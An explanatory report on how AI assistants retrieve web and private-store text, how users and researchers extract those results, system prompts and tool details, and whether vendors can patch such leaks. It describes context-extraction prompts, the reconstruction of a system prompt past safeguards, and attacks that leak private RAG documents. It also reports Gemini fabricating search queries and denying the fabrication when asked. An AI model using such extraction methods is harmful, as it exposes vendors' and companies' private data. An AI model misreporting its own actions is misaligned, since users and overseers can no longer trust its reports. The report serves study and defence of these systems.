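# Intercepting the retrieval step of AI assistants, and whether vendors can patch it

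## How an assistant searches before it answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answer many questions by searching the public web or a private store, such as a company's documents, and then writing an answer from the results. The user normally sees the answer and a few links, but not the searches or most of the text they returned. In March 2025 Dan Petrovic, a specialist in search-engine optimisation, published a way to see some of that text in Google's Gemini. His post, DEJAN AI's *Revealed*, ended by predicting that the method "will almost certainly be patched up in the future". He meant that Google would stop Gemini from printing its search results when users asked for them.

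To judge that forecast one has to know where the search results sit while the assistant works, and what would count as a patch.

Engineers call the general design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: a program searches first, and a language model then generates an answer from the results. The name comes from a May 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and eleven co-authors. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, they paired a language model with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Their reason still applies, because what a model has learned stops at one date until it is trained again, whereas a search can return a page from this morning. Vendors use "grounding" to mean supplying a model with retrieved text so that its answer rests on sources as well as its training. The retrieval step is everything that happens from the user's question until the retrieved text reaches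 the model.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a user in Bristol asks an assistant which dehumidifier is quiet enough for a bedroom and whether they can buy one nearby today.

The app sends the question to the vendor's servers. A program there assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes: the vendor's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new question. The model can then output either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to act. Here the other program is a search engine. Saying that a model "decides" to search need only mean that it produced a tool call instead of an answer. OpenAI tells developers that its models will typically call the search tool when a prompt asks for information from after the training cutoff, the date at which the training data end. A question about what Bristol shops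 have in stock today is one example. Developers who reach the model through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use it, can also force a search. Claude works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model chooses when to search and Anthropic's servers run the searches, repeatedly if necessary.

In its Gemini API documentation of December 2024, Google described a feature called dynamic retrieval, which used a numerical score to decide whether to search. Gemini gave each prompt a prediction score between 0 and 1, which estimated how much the answer would gain from fresh web data. The system searched if the score was at or above a threshold the developer had set, and otherwise the model answered from its training. The default threshold was 0.3, and a threshold of 0 meant a search every time. Google's sample scores ran from 0.13 for a poem about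 peonies to 0.97 for the winner of the latest Formula 1 race. A request to suggest a toy for a two-year-old scored 0.36, enough to trigger a search by default, although Google commented beside the score that the answer didn't need one. In the current documentation, the model itself analyses the prompt and determines whether a search can improve the answer, and there is no threshold for the developer to set.

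If the assistant decides not to search, there are no results to see, and it may invent some if a user presses it to show them. Users can influence whether the assistant searches by how they word the request, and developers can do so through settings. At this stage, the data have been only on the user's and the vendor's machines, so an outsider has nothing to look at yet.

Next the model writes its queries. It rarely sends the question as typed. For the dehumidifier, it might write one query about noise levels in bedrooms and another about stock in Bristol. Writing several searches from one user question is known in the trade as query fan-out. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* gives the example of a user who asks about Albert Einstein's life. Gemini might then write three queries, on his early life and education, the theory of relativity, and his years in the United States. The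 model may also send queries one after another. OpenAI distinguishes a quick mode, in which the model passes the user's query to the search tool and relays the results, from "agentic" search, in which a reasoning model reads the results and decides whether to keep searching. In agentic search, a page the model has just read can shape its next query, which gives the page's author a little influence over where the assistant looks next.

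Sending the queries may be the first time data leaves the vendor. ChatGPT sometimes uses outside search providers. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says they receive the rewritten queries and perhaps the user's general location, but not the user's IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet) or account information. This limits what the provider learns, though the queries themselves can be revealing. If the user has switched on ChatGPT's memory, the model may use it when rewriting a question. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT sends out a search for good vegan restaurants there. The provider therefore receives the word "vegan" even though the user never typed it in that conversation.

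The search engine then consults its index, a store of pages that its crawlers collected earlier, and returns a list. A typical entry holds a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract of the page. Petrovic's post showed Gemini receiving entries of roughly this kind. The list is held on the search engine's machines and then on the vendor's, but other people wrote the text in it, such as a manufacturer, a review site or somebody on a forum. Each of them can change what the assistant will read without touching the vendor's systems, though they may have to wait for the index to update. PPC Land reports that one narrower Google index, built for regulated industries, refreshes its fast-changing content every six hours and all of its content every twenty-four. In a private store, the text comes from whoever can add a document.

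A list of snippets may not be enough, so many assistants then select pages and open them. OpenAI's *Web search* lists three actions for its search tool: running a search, opening a page and finding text within a page, the last two for reasoning models. The tool may fetch live pages by default, but a developer can restrict it to stored copies. The shop in Bristol can log a live fetch, which reaches its own server, but not the use of a stored copy. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a newer version that lets Claude write and run code to filter the results, which can discard text before it enters the context.

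In DEJAN AI's *How big are Google's grounding chunks?*, Petrovic tried to measure how much of a page reaches Gemini. The study covers 7,060 queries and compares the extracts that reached the model with the full text of 2,275 pages. The extracts for the median query totalled 1,929 words. The top-ranked source contributed a median of 531 words and the fifth-ranked 266. On average, pages of under 1,000 words got 61% of their text through, while pages of over 3,000 words got 13%. The total seems to be a typical size rather than the fixed budget of about 2,000 words that Petrovic describes, since the middle half of his queries ranged from 1,546 to 2,325 words. He has kept the data private because they come from clients, so others can't check the figures. If they are roughly right, a sentence at the bottom of a long product page will often never reach the model.

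The vendor's servers add the surviving extracts to the model's context. In Gemini, according to DEJAN AI, each result is labelled with a pair of numbers, the first of which records the query that fetched it. The model reads strangers' text in the same sequence as the vendor's instructions and the user's question, which causes much of the trouble in this field. The model can repeat the retrieved text to the user, as Petrovic got Gemini to do. It can also follow an instruction hidden in a page as if the user had typed it, which is called indirect prompt injection. Only the vendor can open the context directly. The user can reach it through the model's answers, and the page's author can write into it but not read it.

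Finally, the vendor's server sends the answer to the user's browser or app in a payload, which is all the data in the response, including fields that the app never displays. The user sees the text and its citations. In the Gemini API, each citation includes a source's address and the start and end positions of the part of the answer that the source supports.

An assistant can retrieve pages that it doesn't cite. OpenAI notes that its full list of sources is often longer than its list of citations. DEJAN AI's *How AI Search Grounding Actually Works* describes a June 2026 test in which Petrovic put one query about marketing agencies to three vendors' models. OpenAI's received 39 pages, had readable text for 37 and cited 2. Anthropic's received 14 and cited 9. Google's figures were 7 and 7, but DEJAN AI says Google doesn't expose the pages it left unused, so the number retrieved may have been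 higher. The test covered a single query on a single day, which is too little to generalize from.

Wherever the payload came from, it is now on the user's device. The user can read the fields that the page doesn't show by opening the developer tools in an ordinary browser. The user can also change that copy, but the changes don't affect anyone else.

### Who is looking

The word "intercept" covers people in quite different positions.

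A user who examines their own session, as in Petrovic's method, can read the payload and question the model. Most of what they find is their own words and public web text that the vendor fetched for them. The vendor may have reasons to withhold some of the material, such as instructions it regards as its own, but the user is not obviously taking anything from another person.

The author of content that an assistant may retrieve is in nearly the opposite position. The dehumidifier company can change what thousands of users read, but it normally can't see any of their questions. If its motives are bad, it harms other people. An honest author uses the same method, publishing a page and hoping that the assistant retrieves it, so a vendor can't simply shut authors out.

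Other parties can observe an assistant's searches through logs or network traffic. An outside search provider records the queries, a website's server logs the assistant's visit, and the operator of a café's wireless network can see the traffic that passes through it. These observers usually don't alter anything, but they threaten the user's privacy. Encryption hides the contents of a message from the café's operator, but not its size or the fact that it was sent.

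One person can hold two of these positions. A shopkeeper who asks ChatGPT about her own shop is both a user in that session and an author of the page it retrieves. Petrovic was doing something similar when he checked how a maker of cycling jerseys appeared in Gemini's results. The distinction still matters because a fix for one position often does nothing about another. If a vendor deletes a hidden field from its payload, curious users can no longer use it to see the search, but a planted page works as well as before.

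### What "patched" can mean

Software people use "patched" for at least three different results.

The simplest fix is to remove the data or the path to them. For example, an online shop might display only its reviewers' first names, while its server also sends their surnames and home addresses to each visitor's browser. A developer who notices this can stop the server from sending the surnames and addresses. This is a server-side fix because the change happens on the shop's own machines, and it protects every reviewer at once without anyone installing an update.

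A spam filter is a different kind of repair, which this report calls resistance. It makes an attack less likely to succeed but leaves the path open, because legitimate mail has to use it. Spammers reword their messages, some get through, and the filter's owner adjusts it again.

Containment limits what an attack can do if it succeeds. For example, a phone's operating system can deny a torch app access to the owner's contacts. If the app turns out to be malicious, it can still run, but it can't send those contacts to anyone.

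Vendors can protect the payload well by removing the retrieved text from it. In Microsoft's service for grounding with Bing search, according to PPC Land, developers and end users never see the raw retrieved content, only citations and a link to the query. The context is harder to protect because the model has to read the retrieved text in order to answer. Anthropic encrypts the copy of the text that it sends to developers, but DEJAN AI reports that passing this encrypted copy back to Claude in a second turn recovered much of the text as a list of passages, with the long ones shortened in the middle.

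Petrovic's forecast has the same problem. Google can't remove the search results from Gemini's context if Gemini's answers are to be based on them. It can send less text, train Gemini to refuse requests to reveal the results, block replies that look like a dump of them, or keep anything that would be harmful to expose out of the context. Sending less text is partial removal, and the other measures are resistance or containment.

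Each kind of repair also needs its own test. To confirm a removal, a tester inspects the payload and checks that the field is missing. That result holds until the vendor changes the product again. A failed attack on a resistant system is much weaker evidence, because a model's output varies between runs and a request that failed once may succeed later when reworded. The tester has to try many times, preferably including an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. To test containment, the tester lets the attack succeed and checks what the attacker got.

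## Asking the assistant to reveal its search results

The easiest way to find out what an assistant has retrieved is to ask it. This works because the search results are in the context beside the user's question, and a useful assistant has to be able to quote them. If the user asks what a reviewer wrote about a dehumidifier's noise, the model may reply in the reviewer's exact words. Listing all the results takes the same ability, applied to more text. A vendor can instruct or train the model not to reveal the results, but the model sometimes reveals them anyway when a user asks.

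Context extraction means getting a model to output text from its context that the vendor did not mean to show. Petrovic's Gemini test is a mild but unusually instructive case because he published his mistakes along with his results.

### The cycling-jersey test

DEJAN AI dates the original post to 14 March 2025. Petrovic wanted to see how strongly Gemini associated Owayo, a clothing maker, with custom cycling jerseys. He gave the search phrase to an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked for the underlying data instead of an answer. Gemini printed six results in JSON, a text format for exchanging labelled data. Each result had a type, a source, a page title, an address, a snippet and a field called "additional_info". The snippets were a sentence or two long, much like the text under a link on an ordinary results page. Owayo came first, and the selection of results reflected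 Petrovic's location in Australia.

The last field interested Petrovic most. Owayo's entry mentioned online design, high quality, fast delivery and no minimum order. He searched the web for that wording and found no match, so he took it to be Google's own condensed impression of the brand. He told readers that if their brand's entry looked wrong, they might need to work on their websites.

He later corrected this in the same post. According to DEJAN AI, Gemini had received only the query, title, address and snippet, and had written the "additional_info" itself. The printed results support this, because each summary restates the snippet above it. For example, one snippet offers free shipping within Australia on orders over $200, and its summary repeats the offer. Petrovic's web search had correctly shown that the text didn't come from a website, but it couldn't show whether Google had supplied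 the text or Gemini had just written it.

If Gemini added one field, it may have added others. The type and source fields were identical in all six entries and gave the model no information. It seems safer to treat the output as Gemini's version of the results than as an exact copy of the data it received.

Many readers who tried the method got refusals. Gemini often printed some of the results before replying that, as a language model, it couldn't help. These partial results included recent titles and descriptions, which were enough real data to confirm that the method worked. Other readers got made-up results, including dead links. Petrovic attributed these to prompts for which Gemini hadn't searched. He repeated the test in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash with search switched on. The output was consistent with the app's, and a link he followed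 led through Google's redirect to a live page.

Some of Petrovic's colleagues in search-engine optimisation asked how he knew that Gemini received only short snippets. He had collected many thousands of grounded responses over three months without seeing anything longer, and Gemini had given confident, wrong answers about how much text it got. He asked Google for a statement. Then a slightly different request, which told Gemini not to alter the title, address or snippet, returned several paragraphs from Owayo's site. Petrovic confirmed that they matched the site, but he couldn't reproduce the result in the Gemini app.

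So thousands of outputs had been consistent with one another but incomplete. Google may have sent the longer passages only occasionally, as Petrovic suspected, or Gemini may have shortened them as it copied. Petrovic's later measurements of how much text reaches Gemini suggest that long extracts were normal by December 2025.

### Telling a copy from an invention

A user who obtains such a list can't check it against the model's context. Asking the model whether the list is genuine doesn't help either, as Petrovic showed in a November 2025 experiment described in DEJAN's *Gemini 3 hallucinates fan-out queries*. He switched off real searching and wrote all the retrieval data into the model's instructions himself, so he knew the right answer. The data contained five search queries and a note that the list had seven more items, but not the items themselves. When he told Gemini 3 to list the queries,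 it returned twelve.

Gemini's list mixed five real queries with seven false ones, and nothing distinguished them. One of the false queries was about the cost of an Owayo jersey. Petrovic asked whether Gemini had made it up. The first response was a denial, with a detailed explanation of why the search had been needed. After more questioning, the response was that Gemini had inferred the query from a price in its own answer. Petrovic advised reading the queries from the API response and ignoring the model's account.

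Anyone without that access has to compare the output with something outside the conversation. The easiest check is to open the addresses. A working address proves that the page exists, but the model may have learned the address in training. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), a study by a digital-marketing consultancy, covers 1,249 ChatGPT answers from July 2026. In the quicker "instant" mode, 85% of citations pointed to an address that wasn't in the search results, compared with 31% in the slower "thinking" mode. Some came from maps and product cards, which have their own links, and others looked like home pages that the model remembered. RESONEO couldn't separate the two groups. A long address with an arbitrary product number is better evidence of retrieval than a company's home page, because it is harder to guess.

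Text newer than the training data is stronger evidence. If Gemini prints the correct headline of an article published this morning, it must have received that headline from a source other than its training data. Petrovic relied on this check when readers accused him of publishing hallucinations, and it does show that the list was not entirely invented. It doesn't verify the other entries, their order or the names of the fields. The detail must also be hard to predict, because a model could guess that a shop has a page of "2026 prices" without having seen one.

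A tester can also search for the exact wording of a snippet. A long match with the supposed source is good evidence that the text is genuine, although a famous passage might come from training. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the text was made up. RESONEO found that the news items ChatGPT receives are often machine-written summaries, typically around 1,100 characters long, whose wording appears nowhere on the web. These summaries would fail the test that Petrovic applied to "additional_info", even though ChatGPT did receive them.

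A more conclusive method is to plant text that the model can't guess. RESONEO built test pages that included a new random string on each visit, and its server logged each string. If ChatGPT repeated a string, RESONEO could identify the visit that had supplied it. In one trial, an account asked ChatGPT for a page, and the server logged a single visit. Twenty-two minutes later, an unconnected account in another country received the same string, but the server logged no new visit. The text was genuine, but it came from a copy that OpenAI had stored and shared between users. Someone who checked only the server log might have concluded that the second answer was a hallucination. The method works only for people who control a page, and it shows nothing about the rest of the context.

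### When many sessions agree

RESONEO had used agreement between users as its main check in an earlier study, from March 2026, which its co-founder Olivier de Segonzac describes in Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT Search*. The team learned the names of some internal tools by taking apart ChatGPT's mobile app and web client and recording their network traffic, then asked ChatGPT about those tools. OpenAI had safeguards around the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions, but ChatGPT freely described the tools, their operations and the settings each accepted. It listed twelve operations for the web tool, including searching, opening a page, clicking and taking a screenshot.

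Dozens of people repeated the requests in separate sessions and received the same names, settings and operations. Independent guesses would be unlikely to agree in such detail. The names are weaker evidence than the settings, because the team already knew some of the names before it asked. Agreement also can't establish where the description came from, because a model that had learned about its tools in training could describe them identically every time too.

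De Segonzac adds that commands written in the recovered syntax worked when users pasted them into a conversation. That is weak evidence, because a language model often understands a command that isn't quite in the right format. Another part of the study provided better support. Despite OpenAI's safeguards, the team reconstructed a system prompt piece by piece, and it included a default limit of 200 words on how much an answer could paraphrase from one source. In July, RESONEO reported finding the same limit attached to search results in OpenAI's API. This confirmation covered only that one rule, but it didn't depend on ChatGPT's description of itself.

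Differences between sessions are also hard to interpret, because the assistant could report its search results accurately each time and still give different ones. When RESONEO replayed the same prompts, about a third switched to a different search engine, sometimes on the same account two days later.

A leak from Gemini in May 2025 shows how the checks can give conflicting results. In DEJAN's *How Google grounds its LLM, Gemini*, Petrovic describes asking for a technical report and getting a malformed reply with search results in the middle. Each result had a publication time, a snippet, a title, an address and the pair of numbers that Gemini uses to label its results. Partway through the second result, a refusal replaced the message. When Petrovic refreshed the reply, Gemini no longer displayed the results, but it cited them by number and explained the numbers in a closing note. A separate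 session produced the same function names and numbering.

The entries included plausible paper titles with matching catalogue numbers. In another example, the system returned an error because Gemini's search command contained a setting the tool didn't accept. Both details suggest that Gemini had access to real tools and results. But the leaked text was dated Tuesday 4 May 2025, which was a Sunday, and its first result was dated Thursday 7 December 2024, which was a Saturday. In one of the other examples on the page, Gemini's text refers to writing a response from "the simulated output". The numbering scheme is probably real, since it recurred, but the individual outputs are not reliable transcripts, and at least one may be partly made up.

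Petrovic had similar trouble with AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. DEJAN's *AI Mode Internals* reproduces an output in which a year has a number spelled out in the middle and a web address has stray letters in its prefix. The layout still recurred in separate sessions and resembled his earlier finds. A model can apparently preserve the structure of its data while garbling the characters, which makes the dates and addresses hard to use.

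Even a genuine structure can go out of date, so a mismatch with an older leak may only mean that Google has changed the product. DEJAN's *Google AI Search Update*, from December 2025, reports that Gemini's results had changed from a numbered list to a layout with an author field and several snippets in one entry. Petrovic said he didn't yet fully understand the new layout.

The Substack writer metehanai later described, in *Google AI Mode Query Fanouts Extraction Tip (What Do You Think?)*, a prompt that tells AI Mode to act as a logging program and print its search queries at the end of an answer. AI Mode often complied after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. The writer considered Google's defences quite good and warned that the queries might not be accurate. There was no record of the real searches to compare them with. Given Petrovic's experiment with the twelve queries, a plausible list from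 AI Mode is best treated as a guess about what it searched for.

These reports don't show whether Google ever blocked the method Petrovic used in March 2025, because the later attempts used different requests and models. They do show that some form of extraction continued after his forecast.

### Private stores

Petrovic could check Gemini's snippets because they came from public pages, which is also why printing them harmed hardly anyone. The risk is greater when a customer-service assistant searches a company's internal documents, because a customer who extracts its context may obtain text the company never published. Different questions bring different documents into the context, so an attacker who repeats the attack can, over time, reconstruct part of those documents.

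In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Zhenting Qi and colleagues (2024) measured how much retrieved text RAG systems would reveal when built on openly available models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 1.5. The attack combined a question that caused the system to retrieve text with an instruction to repeat that text. It worked on all the model families, and larger models leaked more, possibly because they generally follow instructions better.

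They then tested the attack on GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT whose owners can upload documents. It extracted material from all 25 GPTs that they chose at random, with at most two queries each. In a larger test, 100 queries recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book verbatim, and 3% of a collection of 1,569,000 words. The collection still lost more text than the book, about 47,000 words compared with 32,000, and an attacker could have continued past 100 queries.

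Qi and colleagues also found that they could greatly reduce leakage in the open models by correcting position bias, a model's tendency to give text more or less weight depending on where it appears in the context. The results date from 2024, so the attack's success against a GPT of that time doesn't show how often it would work today. The study still shows that an attacker with no direct access to the store can extract text from it by asking a working assistant enough questions.

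### Refusals, filters and forgetting

A vendor can train the model to refuse requests for its context, but the model has to learn which requests to refuse, and people can ask for the same text in many ways. The result can be uneven. In the RESONEO study, ChatGPT protected the system prompt but described the tools beside it. Refusing more broadly would inconvenience ordinary users. Someone who asks "what did you find?" or "what exactly does that page say about the warranty?" has a good reason to see retrieved text, but their wording may resemble an attacker's.

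The refusals in Petrovic's tests may have come from a separate program that checked Gemini's output. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so it can stop and apologise but can't erase what the user has already seen. In the May 2025 leak, the refusal replaced the earlier text, which suggests that something other than the model removed it. A separate checker would also explain the partial outputs. If the app displays an answer while the model is still writing, the checker can't detect a long copied passage until some of it is on the screen. A vendor could hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, but every user would then wait longer.

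One obvious filter compares the answer with the retrieved text and blocks long matches, such as any run of twenty identical words. This catches a verbatim copy of the search results. But if the user asks for the results in French, the answer will share almost no runs of words with an English source, so the filter will pass it. A close paraphrase also gets through. In both cases, the user still learns the content of the retrieved text.

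The vendor could lower the limit from twenty words to six. The filter would then block more paraphrases that keep some of the original phrasing, though translations would still pass. It would also block an answer that gives a dehumidifier's noise as "38 decibels on its lowest fan setting", if those words came from the manufacturer's page, and a tenant who wants the exact wording of a lease clause would get nothing.

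Comparing meanings instead of words would catch translations, but it would also flag accurate answers, which is a worse problem. Grounding is supposed to make an answer agree with its sources, so the more faithfully an answer summarizes a review, the more likely the filter is to flag it. The filter would need to check whether the user was entitled to the information, which the similarity of two texts doesn't show.

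Yuhao Wang and colleagues (2025) exploited this overlap in *Silent Leaks*. Their attack sends a RAG system natural-looking questions about topics that its private store probably covers, and uses each answer to choose the next topics. It never asks the system to repeat its context. They reported that this worked much better than earlier attacks when defences were in place. They then used the answers to build a substitute RAG system, which performed comparably to the original. A filter that looks for copied passages has little to detect, because each reply is the kind of answer the system is meant to give. Limiting how many questions a user can ask, or which documents they can search, seems more promising.

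ChatGPT's system prompt, as RESONEO reconstructed it, allowed up to 25 words of quotation from a single source, or 10 for song lyrics, in addition to the limit on paraphrase. Reddit was exempt. The prompt presented these as copyright rules, and they would restrict extraction only as a side effect, and not by much. A typical ChatGPT snippet is about 200 characters long, perhaps 35 words. The quotation rule would forbid printing all of it, but the paraphrase limit is several times the snippet's length, so the model could still restate it completely. The rules also work only if the model follows them.

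The remaining fix is to delete the retrieved text once the model has used it. DEJAN's *Search Grounding is Transient*, from March 2026, claims that Gemini and Google's AI search discard the raw snippets after each answer and keep only the conversation. Its evidence is one exchange, in which a user asked an assistant to look up a well-known figure in the industry and list its sources, then asked in the next message whether it still had the snippet from one of them. The assistant no longer had the snippet and wrongly assumed that it had hallucinated the search.

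That is consistent with deletion, but Gemini had been wrong when Petrovic asked it how much text it received. A model's report that it has no snippet doesn't establish what its context contains. Gemini also appeared to keep its results when Petrovic refreshed the reply in May 2025, although Google may treat a refresh differently from a new message, or may have since changed the system. A better test would place a random string in a page, have the assistant retrieve the page without quoting it, and ask for the string in the next message, with new searches switched off. If the assistant never produced the string across many trials and wordings, deletion would be the likely explanation.

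DEJAN attributes the practice to the cost of processing long contexts, not to security. It would still protect against anyone who gains access to a conversation after the search, because the raw text would be gone. To answer follow-up questions, the assistant would have to search again or rely on its own earlier summary, which may have left out the detail the user wants. Deletion between turns also can't stop a request that arrives in the same message as the search, as Petrovic's did in March 2025.

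## Reading search data sent to the browser

Petrovic couldn't tell whether Gemini's printed lists were accurate, because the model had written them. ChatGPT users have often had a better source, because from the summer of 2025 OpenAI's servers sent its search queries to the user's browser along with the answer. Anyone who knew where to look could read them.

The app needs some of the hidden fields in a payload. For example, the code in the browser uses the positions of the words that a source supports to place the citation's link. The vendor uses other fields for its measurements. In July 2026, RESONEO found the label of an internal experiment in the data behind ChatGPT's product listings. The label contained the name of Bright Data, a company that sells web scraping (the automated copying of web pages). Shoppers had no use for the label, but it broke nothing and would have taken time to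 remove.

Encryption doesn't keep these data from the user, because the browser has to decrypt them to use them. In *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources*, Suganthan Mohanadasan, who runs a search-optimisation agency, describes learning this in June 2026. He began with Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, and got the name of OpenAI's server and a lot of encrypted text. He then switched to the Network panel of the browser's developer tools, which lists each response of his own session in readable form.

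ChatGPT sends the browser a live stream while the answer appears and a stored copy when the user reopens the conversation. Some fields exist in only one of them. The label for each question's type, such as shopping or local, was only in the live stream. Mohanadasan admits in *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources* that he searched the stored copies for the label, found nothing and at first declared that it was no longer in use.

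### Exact words, unexplained labels

A query in the payload is much better evidence than a query the model lists on request, because it comes from the tool call that started the search. The payload also records when each step happened. In his running changelog, *ChatGPT*, Mohanadasan (2026) used those times to put the steps of 27 conversations in order. In 21 of them, the first search already contained brand names that he hadn't typed. When he asked for the best AI note-taking app, the first query ended with seven product names, before anything had come back from the web. The names came from the model's training or from what ChatGPT remembered about him.

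OpenAI never documented the payload's fields or promised to keep them, and observers have to guess what they mean. In June every web result carried a field called `result_source` with one of four values: `serp`, `labrador`, `bright` or `oxylabs`. The last two match the names of rival scraping companies, Bright Data and Oxylabs. Mohanadasan saw Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* under `labrador` and concluded that it was a licensed tier limited to major news publishers. He withdrew the theory after Simone De Palma, a reader in Italy with a free account, told him that small Italian sites had the same label there. RESONEO later concluded that `labrador` was OpenAI's own index, supplemented with feeds from publishers and other partners.

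The payload also cannot show which retrieved texts affected the answer. In one conversation that Mohanadasan checked line by line, 84 of the 221 results were Reddit threads, and the answer cited none of them. Those threads may have shaped the opinions in the answer or had no effect on it, and the traffic would look the same either way.

### A year of changes in ChatGPT

By early August 2025, Klaas Foppen had reported in *Inside ChatGPT's Search Engine* that ChatGPT had just begun to include its search queries in the metadata of its responses. Within days, his company Promptwatch, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers, had collected 5,513 prompts that led to a search, 90% of them with exactly two queries. Foppen didn't name the metadata field. In Search Engine Journal's *The Shortcut Behind Some AI Optimization Tools* (2026), search consultant Duane Forrester wrote that tools were reading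 a field named `search_model_queries`.

The durations below run from the first capture that somebody published, so a field may have been there for longer.

| Date | What changed in the browser's data | How long the old form had been readable |
|---|---|---|
| By early August 2025 | Search queries appear in ChatGPT's metadata | – |
| 3–7 March 2026 | Observers report that `search_model_queries` has vanished with GPT-5.3 Instant | About seven months, though the field was still in use later |
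| 23 June 2026 | Mohanadasan captures `result_source` on web results | – |
| 21–22 July 2026 | `result_source` disappears and the list of results changes shape twice | About four weeks |
| Early August 2026 | `search_model_queries` becomes `search_queries` | About a year, with a disputed gap in March |
| 16–20 August 2026 | `search_queries` disappears, and the queries remain in the text of the tool call | About two weeks |
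| 21 August 2026 | Mohanadasan's last check finds the new text still readable | At least a day |

RESONEO and Mohanadasan dated the July change separately. RESONEO's last labelled stream is from 21 July, and its first day without any labels is 22 July. The label appears in 760 of its 1,249 answers. Mohanadasan also gives 21 July, although his changelog suggests that the last labels disappeared from the stored copies about three days later.

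The March entry is harder to accept as written. According to Forrester, the field was "simply gone" once OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, and two well-known practitioners, Chris Long and Jérôme Salomon, noticed this independently. But Mohanadasan found the queries under the same name until early August.

Meanwhile, other people were also reading queries. Writesonic, a marketing-software company, ran 119 conversations on GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4, downloaded the full record of each through ChatGPT's internal interface, and reported extracting every query. Long soon described the new queries in detail in *Holy smokes SEOs, ChatGPT completely changed the way it searches*, where he says that GPT-5.4 often ran four or more searches in a row that were each restricted to a single website. On 8 April, Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, updated Backlinko's *ChatGPT Query Fan-Out Tool*, an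 extension for reading the queries.

So the queries were probably no longer where the tools looked for them, but were still in the full conversation record. Forrester's own article gives some support for this, since it mentions that the German publication SEO Südwest had found a workaround. Alternatively, OpenAI may have dropped the field for a few days and then restored it. OpenAI is less likely to have removed it permanently from GPT-5.3 alone, because Writesonic's conversations included that model. None of these accounts gives the actual reason.

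A change of format in the same week may have added to the confusion. Search Engine Land reports that the model sent its searches as short lines of text separated by vertical bars before GPT-5.3, and as JSON afterwards. A tool written to read only one of these formats would have missed searches sent in the other.

In August the vertical bars came back. On the 16th, Mohanadasan's account still received JSON. On the 20th he put the same question on the same account and found lines like this one:

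`fast|Zendesk AI agents pricing 2026|30|zendesk.com`

Mohanadasan (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks* that "fast" marks a web search and is followed by the query. The last item limits the search to one site. Another item is a number, which was 2 for a share price, 30 for software prices and 3,650 for Reddit threads about coffee in Dubai. Mohanadasan says he is assuming that this is the maximum age of a result in days. Search Engine Land's description of the format before March supports him by calling the item in that position "recency", but it doesn't confirm that the unit is days.

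Other lines in the new format looked up products, businesses or images, and some requested a ready-made display such as a stock chart. An observer whose software could read the August format could therefore learn more from it than from the JSON.

It is also hard to tell whether each change is in the assistant's behaviour or only in the record of it. Around the time of the early August rename, Mohanadasan's answers went from about 12 searches each to about 4. Over roughly the same fortnight, Searchable, a company that tracks more than 5,000 brands, found that the number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. These figures can both be right, because searches and pages are different things and one man's account is a small sample beside thousands of brands. Searchable asked whether ChatGPT had begun to do more research or only to disclose more of it, and left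 the question open.

Mohanadasan last verified his description on 21 August 2026. He had recorded three format changes since June, so the names in the table may have changed again and are worth checking before use.

### What Google stopped sending

Google's AI Overviews are written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. According to RESONEO's *What Google reads, shows and hides in its AI answers* (2026), the consultancy's browser extension could sort an Overview's pages into three groups in February: the sources in the side panel, the citations in the text, and a further list of addresses in the page's scripts, which RESONEO took to be the pages used for grounding. By July, the addresses in the scripts matched the visible citations one for one, so the extension could no longer show which pages Google had considered and dropped.

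RESONEO couldn't find the fan-out queries of Google's AI search either. It examined 16 captures, and each contained only the user's own query. The word "fanout" did appear in the source code, but as the name of an animation.

Web Guide, another Google product, discloses much more. It is an opt-in experiment for users in the United States that groups search results by theme and adds summaries written by a model. For the query "what is a sd card", Google stated on the page that it had analysed 21 results and selected 12. RESONEO found that the 21 results had index numbers with gaps in the sequence. The highest number implied that there had been 45 candidates, 24 of which were dropped before the model read them.

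The figures of 21 and 12 are Google's own, but 45 is an inference and probably a minimum, because any candidates Google discarded from the end of the list would leave no gap. RESONEO also counted 14 documents cited in the text, six of which had no card on the page. That leaves three documents that the model read but Google neither displayed nor cited.

Web Guide can't replace the lost data on AI Overviews, because the two products use separate channels. It's more useful for studying AI Mode, because both fetch their data through the same address on Google's servers, and between a third and a half of the pages that AI Mode cited were also among those Web Guide had read. Captures need careful interpretation, because adding a setting to the web address forces Web Guide to appear, but RESONEO found that this made the pool of candidates two to four times larger than when Google showed Web Guide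 unprompted.

### Why a working capture fails

A program that reads a payload usually follows a fixed path, for instance to the list called "results" and then to the field called "source" in each entry. On 22 July OpenAI grouped ChatGPT's results by website, which moved them one level deeper, and changed the reference in each entry from text to a small set of fields. Programs that followed the old path no longer found the results. Many of them show an empty list instead of an error when this happens, so the user may conclude that ChatGPT didn't search.

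An empty field may mean that OpenAI renamed or moved it, or that there was nothing to record because ChatGPT didn't search. Mohanadasan found in late July that ChatGPT's default setting had become "auto", which picks a model for each message, so the same question can lead to a search in one session and an answer from training in the next.

OpenAI also treats groups of accounts, called cohorts, differently. In early July, David Konitzny, a researcher in Germany, published a screenshot in which a lawn-mower review had a fifth source label, `bing`. Mohanadasan asked his own ChatGPT about the same page that week, and the page was labelled `bright`. He then searched his last 30 conversations and found no `bing` labels. Salomon passed RESONEO captures from June in which `bing` accounted for 93.7% of the sources on a Team account, the plan for small businesses, while a free account had none on the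 same day.

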